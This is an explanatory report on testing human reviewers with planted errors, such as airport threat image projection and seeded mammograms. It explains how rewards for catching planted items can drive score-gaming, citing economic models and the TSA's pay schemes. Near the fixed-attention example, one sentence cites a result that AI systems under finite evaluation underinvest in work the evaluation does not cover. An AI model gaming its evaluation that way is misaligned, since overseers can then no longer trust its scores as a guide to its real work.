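# Rewarding and Punishing Reviewers for Catching Planted Errors: Effects on What They Detect

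## How planted items test reviewers, and what it means to attach consequences

Organisations that rely on people to spot rare problems often test them by slipping known problems into the work. Airports insert pictures of guns and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, and one hospital added mammograms with confirmed cancers to its radiologists' ordinary caseload. In this report, a reviewer is the person or AI model checking the work, a planted item is a problem inserted as a test, and the catch rate is the share of planted items that a reviewer detects. Airport researchers call this the hit rate. Some organisations use the catch rate only to learn where detection is weak. Others attach consequences to it, such as certification, pay, retraining or dismissal. It then matters whether a higher catch rate still means that reviewers find more real errors, the ones nobody planted.

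### One planted gun at a checkpoint

A screener logs in to the X-ray machine at a cabin-baggage lane with a personal ID. The machine runs threat image projection (TIP), software that stores X-ray images of weapons and explosives. When a rucksack goes through, the software merges an image of a pistol into the rucksack's X-ray image at a random position, so the monitor shows a pistol that isn't in the bag.

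If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately displays a message that the pistol was a projection and logs a hit. The screener then has to look at the same bag again without the pistol to check its real contents. If the screener lets the set time run out, the system displays a message that the pistol was missed and logs a miss. If the screener presses the button when the software has inserted nothing, the system displays a message to that effect, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, and Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe this procedure for cabin baggage.

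TIP systems usually insert a threat image into the X-rays of 1 to 4% of bags. The rate was 2.9% at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied. The software there drew on two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with every weapon or bomb photographed from four angles. Over four years, 728 screeners responded to about 1.2 million planted images. The average screener saw 345 of them in half a year.

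### Why anyone plants errors

When an airport screener misses a knife in a bag, normally nothing happens on the flight and nobody learns of the miss. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one at work, so an airport that counted only real threats would have almost no cases to measure. When the airport plants an item, it knows the right answer in advance and can check whether the screener found it.

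Reviewers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the experiment that started this line of research, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about baggage screening found 27% of the items that appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags, compared with 92% of those that appeared in more than 1%.

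The hospital case shows the effect among experts doing their real job. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast-screening service's caseload over nine months, under fictitious names. The cases went in slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers, and none reported recognising a planted case. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. But people would presumably try harder for apparently real patients than for an experiment, so motivation probably does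 not explain the gap.

The idea of planting items to improve detection is older than airport TIP. Research on this sort of watchkeeping began in the Second World War, after British airborne radar operators proved surprisingly bad at noticing enemy submarines. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent remarked that people had often suggested making radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient by the "insertion of artificial signals interspersed amongst the real ones". These signals were meant to help the inspectors. They can also be used to grade individual inspectors, which became easy once computers could insert the signals and log every response.

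### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

Flagging a bag that contains a threat is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a harmless bag is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. How many of each a reviewer produces depends on sensitivity, which is the ability to tell bad items from good ones, and on the criterion, which is the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before flagging.

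The distinction comes from signal detection theory, which Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, set out for this task. Every bag gives the screener some impression of danger, strong or weak. Bags with threats give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and the screener flags whatever exceeds the criterion. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in units of their standard deviation:

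d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The usual measure of the criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to flag. The table uses invented counts for one screener who inspects 100 bags with threats and 1,000 without, first flagging sparingly and then freely.

| | Flagging sparingly | Flagging freely |
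|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 93 |
| Misses | 20 | 7 |
| False alarms | 50 | 150 |
| Correct rejections | 950 | 850 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The catch rate has gone up by 13 points, but this comes with 100 more needless searches, and the screener is no better at telling a dangerous bag from a harmless one.

In real baggage screening d′ itself needs some care. Sterchi and colleagues told 31 professional screeners to flag more readily than usual, and their d′ fell, although nothing had happened to their eyesight or training. The likely reason is that threats vary a great deal in difficulty, so the impressions they give spread more widely than those of harmless bags, whereas d′ assumes equal spread. A related measure, d_a, allows for unequal spread:

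d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The parameter s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with threats. In the first experiment, d_a stayed constant with s at 0.6, and a second experiment with 124 security officers gave an s of about 0.5. With s at 0.5, the screener in the table who tripled the false alarms would catch about 87% of threats instead of 93%, and d′ would appear to drop from 2.5 to 2.2. Anyone comparing d′ before and after a bonus is introduced could mistake a greater willingness to flag bags for a loss of skill.

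A more basic problem with cabin TIP is that it yields no proper false alarm rate. When a screener presses the button and the software has inserted nothing, the system records a "non-TIP alarm", whether the screener flagged the bag needlessly or found a real knife. Hofer and Schwaninger found that non-TIP alarm rates among 333 cabin screeners ran from 0 to 19%, so screeners differ in how readily they flag. Checked-baggage screeners often work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show them complete stored images of bags, some of them harmless, and count false alarms on the harmless ones.

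*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, reviewers' criterion shifted towards "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true figure may be lower, but the direction is hardly in doubt. The shift was larger when participants received feedback after every trial, perhaps because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A TIP system gives screeners no feedback on the ordinary bags they pass, so it is unclear how far the feedback result applies to airports.

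Planted items can partly offset people's tendency to miss rare targets, but the benefit may not extend to targets unlike those planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T, scattered through the task and each followed by feedback, raised the share of ordinary Ts that the students found, and false alarms stayed very low. The researchers then had 160 other students look for either a T or an O. When every planted letter was a T, detection of Ts improved but detection of Os did not, and the reverse happened when every planted letter was an O. In a further experiment, the researchers planted one letter four times as often as the other and tracked eye movements. The students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter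 planted more often but did not examine more of the display, which suggests why the benefit was specific to the planted letter.

Planted items are not always the best remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

### Covert tests

In a covert test, a person carries a real or simulated prohibited item through the checkpoint unannounced. Because the item is physically in the bag or on the body, the test covers parts of the job that TIP cannot, such as hand searches and pat-downs. The monitor shows no message and no projected image that might look odd. Screeners who see threats only as TIP projections may also start to assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no projection in it, and covert tests correct this habit.

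Covert tests produce few results per screener. In their comparison of the two methods, Buser and colleagues had about 2.5 covert tests per screener over four years, against an average of 1,072 planted images. Two or three results are too few to distinguish a good screener from a lucky one. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) therefore uses both methods, along with annual proficiency reviews, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

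### What a catch rate is for

The same log of hits and misses can be used for different purposes, one of which is to diagnose the system. In the United Kingdom, the security company QinetiQ compiles TIP data from airports into a monthly summary for the aviation regulator and the transport ministry, with performance broken down by type of threat, according to the company's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. If screeners across a whole airport miss knives, the fault probably lies in training or equipment, and the authority doesn't need to identify individual screeners.

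Planted items also give reviewers feedback. The message after each planted image tells screeners how they are doing, which they don't otherwise learn on the job. On an archived web page titled *Threat Image Projection*, the TSA said it used the projections to keep officers "focused and attentive", and also mentioned evaluating individuals and designing training.

TIP software also makes it easy to judge reviewers by how they handle planted items. In *Threat Image Projection*, the manufacturer Rapiscan lists a function that compares screeners by their hits, misses and non-TIP alarms. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU rules, screeners must retrain if their catch rate falls below a set minimum. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners by their scores.

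Judging individuals requires much better data than diagnosing a system. Each screener gets a random draw of planted images, some easy and some hard, so part of any difference between two screeners' catch rates is luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Testing guides recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, preferably 0.9, when a result has consequences for the person. Buser and colleagues calculated that, on average, each screener would need to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Screeners saw an average of 345 in half a year, which makes a score reliable enough for a first warning but arguably not for a dismissal. In the last half-year of the data, most screeners' scores were so high that they differed little, so a reliability of 0.9 would have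 required 728 images, more than any screener had seen.

### What stakes can do to the score

The other difficulty comes from the stakes themselves, so more data will not fix it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a poorer guide to its goal once people stand to gain or lose by it. Without stakes, a screener's catch rate is a by-product of looking for threats, but once rewards or penalties depend on it, the screener has a reason to do anything that raises it, whether or not that helps to find a real bomb.

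Reviewers respond to these consequences in some ways the organisation wants. They concentrate, practise and learn what a detonator looks like from the side. But feature tuning, over-flagging and corrupting the test also raise the catch rate, without making reviewers better at recognising real errors.

Feature tuning means looking for whatever distinguishes the planted items instead of looking for the features of real errors. The students who looked first for the planted letter were doing something close to this. They received course credit but no reward for their score. In airport screening, the distinguishing feature may be an artifact, a visible flaw that marks an image as planted. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) warn that screeners who hunt for artifacts might miss real threats, and that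 their scores would not be a valid measure of detection.

Over-flagging is the move from the left column of the table to the right one. A screener who flags more bags will also stop some real threats, so over-flagging is not pure gaming. But a scheme that counts only hits does not penalize the extra searches, so the screener has no reason to stop at a sensible level.

Corrupting the test includes tipping people off that a test is coming and quietly changing the test to make it easier. Supervisors may be better placed than screeners to do this. According to Rapiscan, a supervisor or manager can change how often the software inserts an image, how long the screener has to decide, which categories of threat appear and what the image library contains. Filling the library with easy images would raise every screener's catch rate.

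## Predicting how reviewers will respond to a reward for catching planted items

A reward for catching planted items can make reviewers look harder, or it can just make them better at spotting planted items. Economists have modeled both outcomes. In one model, checkers have no financial reason to check unless someone secretly plants violations for them to find. In the other, paying for work an employer can measure draws effort away from work it can't. The models differ mainly in what they assume reviewers can do, so predicting how a particular group will respond requires knowing which assumptions fit their job.

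### Paying someone to check when there is usually nothing to find

David Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), a working paper that became an *American Economic Review* article in 2012, makes the case for rewards. In its example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills and report any mismatch. Only Bob knows whether he has counted. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one every night without opening the till. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same problem. Bob has no reason to lie if he gets a flat wage, but he also has no reason to count.

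Ann's solution is to take money from the till herself on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts. Rahman compares Bob to an airport screener, since only the screener knows whether they are studying the bag or daydreaming. Rahman treats projected bombs and covert tests as contracts of the same sort. Another example is Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, where workers check some images whose quality is already known. Police departments have also dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who would hand them in.

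In Rahman's formal model, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday. The employer usually tells Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, tells him to shirk, and pays Robinson if his report matches the instruction. Suppose watching Friday costs Robinson effort worth $1 and the employer orders shirking 2% of the time. Under Rahman's formula, Robinson then receives $50 (1/0.02) for correctly reporting shirking and about $1.02 (1/0.98) for correctly reporting work.

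If Robinson watches, he expects $1 from each of the two payments, less $1 for his effort, which leaves $1. If he doesn't watch and always reports work, he expects 0.98 × $1.02, or $1. If he doesn't watch and always reports shirking, he expects 0.02 × $50, which is also $1. Watching leaves him no worse off, and slightly higher payments would make it the better choice. Always reporting shirking gains him nothing because he gives up the payment for correctly reporting work.

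Paying only for real errors would not work nearly as well when real errors are rare. Suppose that inspecting an item properly takes effort that a reviewer values at one cent and always reveals any error. If one item in a million contains a real error, the reward per error has to exceed $10,000 to make inspection worthwhile. If the organisation also plants errors in 2% of items and pays for those, a reward of more than 50 cents per error is enough.

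Designers of blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers with no central authority, face the same problem when they need some participants to check the work of others, and they call it the verifier's dilemma. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove that if honest work always passes inspection and inspection has any cost, no system of payments can keep everyone always working honestly and always checking. Once cheating disappears, checkers have nothing to find and stop looking, and cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues note that planted errors solve this for checkers who are merely lazy, as long as the expected reward for finding the errors covers the cost of checking.

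In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) use planted errors in TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations to strangers. TrueBit forces some of the strangers who perform computations to submit a wrong answer, pays them for it, and penalises them if they submit a right one. Whoever catches the error wins a large prize. They chose this design because paying people to check gives no assurance that anyone does, and paying for bugs without planting any attracts only people who expect bugs to exist.

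The dilemma is more severe on a blockchain than at a checkpoint, because most human reviewers paid a flat wage would still do some checking. But a bonus only for finding real bombs would do little to motivate a screener, who will probably never see one.

### Why planted and real errors must look alike

The argument works only if the reviewer has no cheaper way to find planted errors than doing the job. Suppose planted images have a faint outline that a reviewer can spot at a glance. The glance costs the reviewer 0.2 cents, and a proper search costs one cent. With errors planted in 2% of items and a reward of 60 cents, either method earns 1.2 cents per item, so the search leaves a profit of 0.2 cents and the glance a profit of 1 cent. Raising the reward to $6 doesn't help, because it raises the earnings from both methods equally. Their earnings differ only on real errors, which are too rare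 to matter to the reviewer's income.

In Rahman's examples this problem doesn't arise, because the planted violation is real. Ann really takes the money and Friday really stops working, whereas a projected pistol is only a picture. Rahman does suggest that the employer could avoid losing Friday's work by secretly asking him to do something harmless instead of shirking, such as changing the colour of his socks. This works if Robinson can't see the socks without also seeing whether Friday is working. Otherwise Robinson will get good at spotting changes of socks rather than shirking.

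Reviewers can also recognize a planted error by its origin. According to *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023), which examines another blockchain design, probably only some participants, such as members of the foundation behind the blockchain, would make mistakes on purpose. Checkers might then inspect only those participants' work. The airport equivalent would be a lane or shift on which screeners know the projection software is running.

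Rare planted errors require large rewards, which make shortcuts more tempting. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors TrueBit's "Achilles' heel", because people will look for ways to collect the prize without checking anything. The errors must therefore seem random to the checkers, and the participants who submit them must have no incentive to reveal that they were forced. An organisation can reduce the temptation by planting errors more often and paying less for each catch. In the earlier example, planting errors in 4% of items instead of 2% halves the necessary reward to 25 cents but interrupts the real work more often.

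### Where reviewers differ from Bob

Taken literally, Ann's contract makes Bob lose his wage if he reports a mismatch on a night when a waiter stole from the till and Ann took nothing. Robinson and Friday don't have this problem because Friday's own pay gives him a reason to follow instructions, so he shirks only when the employer tells him to. But an airport can't write contracts with smugglers, so anyone who adapts the scheme for reviewers has to investigate flags on items where nobody planted anything, by opening the bag or getting a second reading, and credit the reviewer if the error is real.

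Robinson also sees the truth whenever he watches, but reviewers who look carefully still miss things. If a careful search finds 70% of planted errors, the 50-cent reward has to rise to about 71 cents to cover the cost of searching, and each reviewer's pay depends partly on luck. A penalty for misses will sometimes fall on reviewers who searched carefully. Some of them may lack skill rather than diligence, and a stronger incentive to look won't help them much.

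In Rahman's model, the payments needed can grow without limit as planted violations become rarer. Rahman acknowledges that real payments have limits and treats the result as a benchmark. The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion, because the worker can tell the monitor what the employer asked him to do. Rahman shows that different payments can remove the worker's reason to volunteer this information, but nothing prevents the monitor from buying it unless the scheme includes another worker.

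Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, concludes that when guardians monitor one another in a chain, monitoring fails altogether if neighbours have no ethical motives and can strike deals to avoid punishment, and if rewards and punishments have an upper limit. Most organisations have limits on what they can pay or how severely they can punish, so they have to rely partly on the honesty of whoever runs the test.

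### When pay covers only part of the job

The case against rewards starts from the fact that employers can measure only some of what they want from a worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to concentrate on the basic skills that standardised tests measure and to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

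In the model, a worker adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns. Suppose that only one of two tasks is measurable, and that the worker doesn't mind uncertain pay. If the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus for the measurable one is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder further effort on one task becomes as the worker puts more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete for attention, which shrinks the best bonus, sometimes to zero or below. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus than the measured task alone would justify.

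Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care, and without care the job is worthless. For a flat fee, the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the owner can ask for some of each. Any bonus for finishing on time moves all the effort to speed, so the best bonus is zero, even though the builder responds strongly to money.

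Planted items are worse than school tests in one respect, because schools want pupils to learn the basic skills in the test, whereas finding a picture of a pistol protects nobody. But a careful search of the whole bag finds both planted and real items, so the bonus also pays for some of the effort the airport wants.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A screening manager can't do this, because planted and real threats arrive on the same belt. They add that an employer can encourage one activity by making competing activities less rewarding. A screening manager could do this by removing the flaws that make planted images easy to recognise.

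### One bonus with opposite effects

An invented example shows how the same bonus can improve or damage detection of real items. A screener can put effort *a* into looking for features of planted items, such as their artifacts, and effort *g* into general search. Planted catches rise by 0.4*a* + 0.3*g* and real catches rise by 0.4*g*, where 0.1 means ten percentage points. The bonus is 1 per unit of planted catches.

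Suppose first that the screener can work harder, at a personal cost of ½(*a*² + *g*²). The screener then maximises

0.4*a* + 0.3*g* − ½(*a*² + *g*²)

A reviewer increases each kind of effort until its marginal cost (*a* or *g*) equals its marginal reward, so *a* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.3. The planted catch rate rises by 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25, and the real catch rate rises by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

Now suppose that attention is fixed, so that *a* + *g* = 1. Without the bonus, the screener has no reason to look for signs of planting and puts all attention into general search. With the bonus, the screener earns 0.4 per unit of attention spent on the features of planted items and 0.3 per unit spent on general search, and so moves all attention to *a*. Detection of real items falls by 0.4, the full amount that general search had contributed.

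| | *a* after the bonus | *g* after the bonus | Change in planted catch rate | Change in real catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort can grow | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.25 | +0.12 |
| Attention is fixed | 1 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.40 |

The manager sees the catch rate rise in both cases. Whether the bonus helped or did serious harm depends on whether reviewers could increase their effort, and the manager can't tell that from the catch rate.

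The harm also depends on the shortcut being a better use of attention than general search. If better images cut the return on *a* from 0.4 to 0.2, it no longer is, and reviewers with a fixed amount of attention shift none of it to the shortcut. If reviewers can increase their effort, then with the same images planted catches rise by 0.13 and real catches by 0.12, so the score becomes a fairly accurate guide to the gain in real detection.

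Screeners may also care about finding real threats. If a screener values a unit of real catches at *m*, general search is worth 0.3 + 0.4*m* to them, and a screener with a fixed amount of attention keeps it there as long as *m* is more than 0.25. With a bonus of 4 instead of 1, *m* would have to exceed 1. A modest bonus might therefore leave a conscientious screener's attention where it was, while a large one diverts it. The switch is sudden because the example assumes straight-line returns, and diminishing returns would make it more gradual. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves a related result for AI systems that have a fixed budget of effort and give some weight to the real goal. They put no more effort than they should, and generally less, into work that the evaluation doesn't cover.

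A bonus can be too large even when reviewers can work harder. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is the mismatch between the effort a measure rewards and the effort that serves the goal, and risk is the noise in the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already cited a model of Baker's in which an imperfect measure leads workers to put effort in the wrong places, so employers do best with weaker incentives.

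In the example, suppose that a unit of real detection is worth 1 to the airport. A bonus of 1 produces real detection worth 0.12, but the airport will eventually have to pay screeners 0.125 for the extra effort, a net loss of 0.005. The best bonus is 0.48, for a net benefit of about 0.03, compared with 0.08 if the airport could reward real detection directly. If screeners dislike uncertain pay, noise in the score is a reason to lower the bonus further.

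To apply these models, a manager has to judge how much more effort reviewers can give. A screener with a long queue and a few seconds for each bag can't search much longer, but one whose mind is wandering could pay more attention in the same time. A radiologist may be able to spend longer on each image. The students studied by Becker and colleagues resembled the fixed-attention case, because they changed where they looked first but didn't search more, although they had no bonus to earn.

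In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers choose where to direct their effort, but reviewers may not be making such a choice. A screener who receives feedback after every planted image can learn to notice artifacts in those images without deciding to game the score. But a screener who studies detonators to earn this month's bonus may spot real ones more easily next month, which makes the two kinds of effort complements. The example also leaves out over-flagging, which takes no extra effort of either kind. Rahman's contract discourages it by paying for correct all-clears.

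### How much to tell reviewers about the test

Rahman's argument requires secrecy about which items are planted, but it doesn't settle whether reviewers should know what kinds of error to expect. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, offers an analogy with speed traps. Police who can patrol only a few miles of road can hide, so that drivers risk a fine everywhere, or announce where they are, so that drivers slow down there. Hiding is better if the average risk of a fine is enough to slow drivers down. Otherwise, hidden police deter nobody, while announced police at least make a few miles safer.

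Suppose there are 20 kinds of bomb component, a test covers four of them, and a screener earns $50 for each tested kind they can recognise. If the four are secret, the expected reward for learning any one kind is $10. A screener who needs $8 worth of effort to learn each kind will learn all 20. One who needs $20 worth of effort will learn none, but would learn the four tested kinds if the airport announced them. Lazear therefore favours announcing the exact requirements to people who find learning hard, and setting a vaguer standard for more able people. For reviewers, this suggests giving new recruits a list to study and not telling experienced staff which kinds of error will be planted.

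Organisations face a similar choice about when to test reviewers. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that the best way to minimise crime can include random crackdowns, short periods of especially intense surveillance. By the same reasoning, an organisation with too few planted items to keep everyone alert all year might do better to concentrate them in a few randomly chosen weeks and tell reviewers when those weeks begin.

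Both arguments depend on partial protection being a partial success. That is reasonable for speeding, where each mile of slower traffic saves some lives, but much less so for bombs, because an attacker who learns of the list or the schedule can choose an untested component or a week with little or no testing. A hospital takes less risk than an airport when it announces part of the test, because the announcement doesn't affect where cancers appear on a mammogram.

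## Choosing the consequence: feedback, retraining, pay or dismissal

Any test will sometimes fail a good reviewer. If the consequence is retraining, the reviewer loses an afternoon, but if it is dismissal, the reviewer loses a job and the organisation loses someone competent. A harsher consequence therefore requires a better test, and it also gives reviewers more reason to game the test. Most of the cases below are American because the TSA has tried nearly every option on its own workforce since 2001. Much of its detection data is secret, so it is easier to describe how its schemes worked than to tell whether they helped screeners find more bombs.

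### Feedback and nothing more

The mildest choice is only to tell reviewers how they did, as TIP software does when it reveals that a pistol was a projected image. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, students found more ordinary targets after planted trials with feedback, even though nothing depended on their scores, so feedback can help without a reward.

The TSA came close to this approach with PACE, a programme of covert checkpoint visits that it ran from 2011 to 2015. About 640 times a year, evaluators used checklists to record whether officers gave clear instructions, stayed calm and followed procedure. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that TSA policy did not require retraining for officers who failed, but left the decision to the federal security director, who is in charge of screening at an airport. PACE measured conduct rather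 than detection, but a scheme for planted items could work the same way.

Reviewers have little reason to game a score that doesn't affect their pay or job, so the score is more likely to be accurate. But like Rahman's Bob on a flat wage, they also have no financial reason to check carefully. Feedback helps a screener who wants to improve but does little for one who has stopped paying attention.

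### Retraining

TSA policy requires federal security directors to check TIP results every month and to send any officer whose catch rate falls below a secret target to remedial training. A statute requires screeners who fail a covert test to complete remedial training before returning to the task concerned.

Retraining suits a low monthly score because it does little harm if the score is low by chance. Screeners at the airport studied by Buser and colleagues saw an average of 58 planted images a month. With that many images, a screener who catches 85% in the long run would fall below an 80% target about one month in seven by chance. Sending that person to a refresher course would waste little, but cutting their pay would be unfair.

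Retraining is also easy to neglect. For *Screener Training and Performance Measurement Strengthened* (2005), GAO asked the TSA for 12 memos that should have confirmed retraining after failed covert tests, and the TSA could produce only one. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports sent no TIP results to headquarters. Some had switched TIP off for long periods because their new X-ray machines couldn't run the software. Others had old machines that couldn't upload results automatically, and nobody had uploaded them by hand. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said they used TIP results to decide who needed training, but headquarters couldn't be sure that every airport did.

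Even where retraining took place, the TSA had little evidence that it worked. When GAO reported in 2016, the TSA surveyed people who took certain courses and tested what some of them had learned, but it did not measure whether training improved the agency's results. After the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported serious failures in covert tests run in the spring of 2015, the TSA put about 98% of its screeners through an eight-hour course within months. That may have been the right response to an emergency, but it left the agency without an untrained group for comparison.

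Retraining can only fix gaps in a reviewer's knowledge. It won't help a screener who knows what a detonator looks like but wasn't paying attention. It can also do harm if the course uses the same images as the test, because screeners may just get better at recognising those images.

EU law treats planted images first as a form of training. As adopted in 2015, point 11.4 of Commission Implementing Regulation 2015/1998 requires X-ray screeners to keep practising image recognition. Their employer can either give them at least six hours of classroom or computer training every six months or use TIP at work, provided that the library has at least 6,000 images and the screener spends at least a third of working hours on the equipment. Employers must record the test results and show them to the screener, and may take them into account at recertification, which X-ray screeners face at least every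 three years. Point 12.5 covers the software and, for instance, forbids any sign that a projected image is coming. Neither point sets a catch rate below which a screener must retrain. The minimum that Riz à Porta and colleagues mention presumably comes from the more detailed, confidential EU rules or from national programmes.

### Pay: the PASS system

On April 1, 2006, the TSA introduced the Performance Accountability and Standards System (PASS), which tied officers' annual raises and bonuses to a rating. The TSA directive for October 2006 to September 2007 sets out four levels: "Role Model of Excellence", "Exceeds Standards", "Achieves Standards" and "Does Not Meet Standards". For ordinary officers, the rating combined technical proficiency, competencies, readiness for duty, training and development, and collateral duties. Gale Rossides, then the agency's deputy administrator, told a Senate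 subcommittee that the competencies included customer service and conflict management (*Statement of Gale Rossides*, 2008).

The same rating determined whether officers kept their jobs. Officers had to be recertified to keep working as screeners, and recertification required a rating of "Achieves Standards" or better. An officer could therefore lose both the raise and the job after a single bad year, although the directive provided for remedial training and improvement plans first.

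It is unclear whether TIP catch rates counted toward the rating. The directive never mentions TIP and leaves the scoring to a "Z-Card" that the agency gave its staff each year. The annual proficiency review did count, and it included an X-ray image test, so officers' pay depended partly on finding threats in test images. But *Detailed Information on the Transportation Security Administration*, a federal assessment from the same period, lists the share of screeners above a national TIP standard as a measure of the agency, and PASS as the way to hold individual officers accountable. PASS therefore tied pay to a mixture of test results and supervisors' judgments, and cannot show what happens when an employer pays for TIP hits alone.

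The TSA soon added a fifth level, "Achieves Plus". The table shows the performance pay Rossides reported for 2007, on top of a 3.5% raise for everyone. The last column applies the figures to a salary of $30,000, the average Gage (2008) gave at the same hearing in *Improving Performance*. John Gage was president of the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union that represented screeners.

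| Rating | Share of officers rated | Extra raise | Bonus | First-year value on $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role Model of Excellence | 15.4% | 3.5% | $2,000 | $3,050 |
| Exceeds Standards | 46.0% | 2% | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Achieves Plus | 26.7% | 1% | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| Achieves Standards | 11.6% | None | $500 | $500 |
| Does Not Meet Standards | Under 1% | None | None | $0 |

These are substantial sums for someone earning $30,000, but they increase unevenly from one rating to the next. Moving from "Achieves Plus" to "Exceeds Standards" brought $300 in the first year, though the raise continued in later years. Since detection was only one part of the rating, the reward for finding a few more threats in test images must have been small for most officers.

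Rossides argued that the scheme worked. In her oral statement, she said that people do better work when it earns them more money. In the first year, only 2% of officers were rated as role models and 20% as exceeding standards, according to Government Executive's *TSA to modify screener pay system* (2007). A year later, the two groups made up 61% of officers. Rossides thought this increase suggested that the prospect of more pay had driven officers to excel.

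The near tripling of top ratings in twelve months is weak evidence that skill improved. Supervisors produced part of each rating, and their own ratings depended on how well they ran PASS. The agency had also changed the rules between the two years, partly in response to staff complaints. The increase looks more like generous marking than a large gain in skill, and Rossides offered no detection figures that could show which it was.

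The budget also limited the rewards for higher ratings. Total payouts rose by only 13%, from $67.9 million to $76.8 million, so each good rating had to be worth less. AFGE's *TSA Employees Say Pay Raise Package Inequitable* criticized the reduction for officers who exceeded standards, from a 3% raise and $2,000 for 2006 to 2% and $1,000 for 2007. An employer that promises rewards for meeting a standard has to be ready to pay them if most people meet it.

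A broad rating gives officers less reason to neglect work that an image test can't measure, since supervisors can notice things such as a careless pat-down. But Gage said that officers could earn extra points for collateral duties such as clerking and records management, and that managers gave these duties to their favourites. Whether or not he was right about favouritism, the extra points did not reflect better bomb detection.

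Officers also doubted that effort was rewarded, and money can change people's behavior only if they expect it to depend on what they do. Gage cited a 2007 staff survey in which well over half did not believe that their raises depended on how well they did their jobs, and only a third thought their appraisal fairly reflected their performance.

### How the TSA separated pay from tests

The TSA first used a simpler pass-fail system to decide who received bonuses. Route Fifty's *TSA performance bonuses are pass-fail* (2003) describes it as an interim system borrowed from the Federal Aviation Administration. PASS replaced the two outcomes with four levels and then five, and in 2008 the TSA replaced the named levels with a score out of 100.

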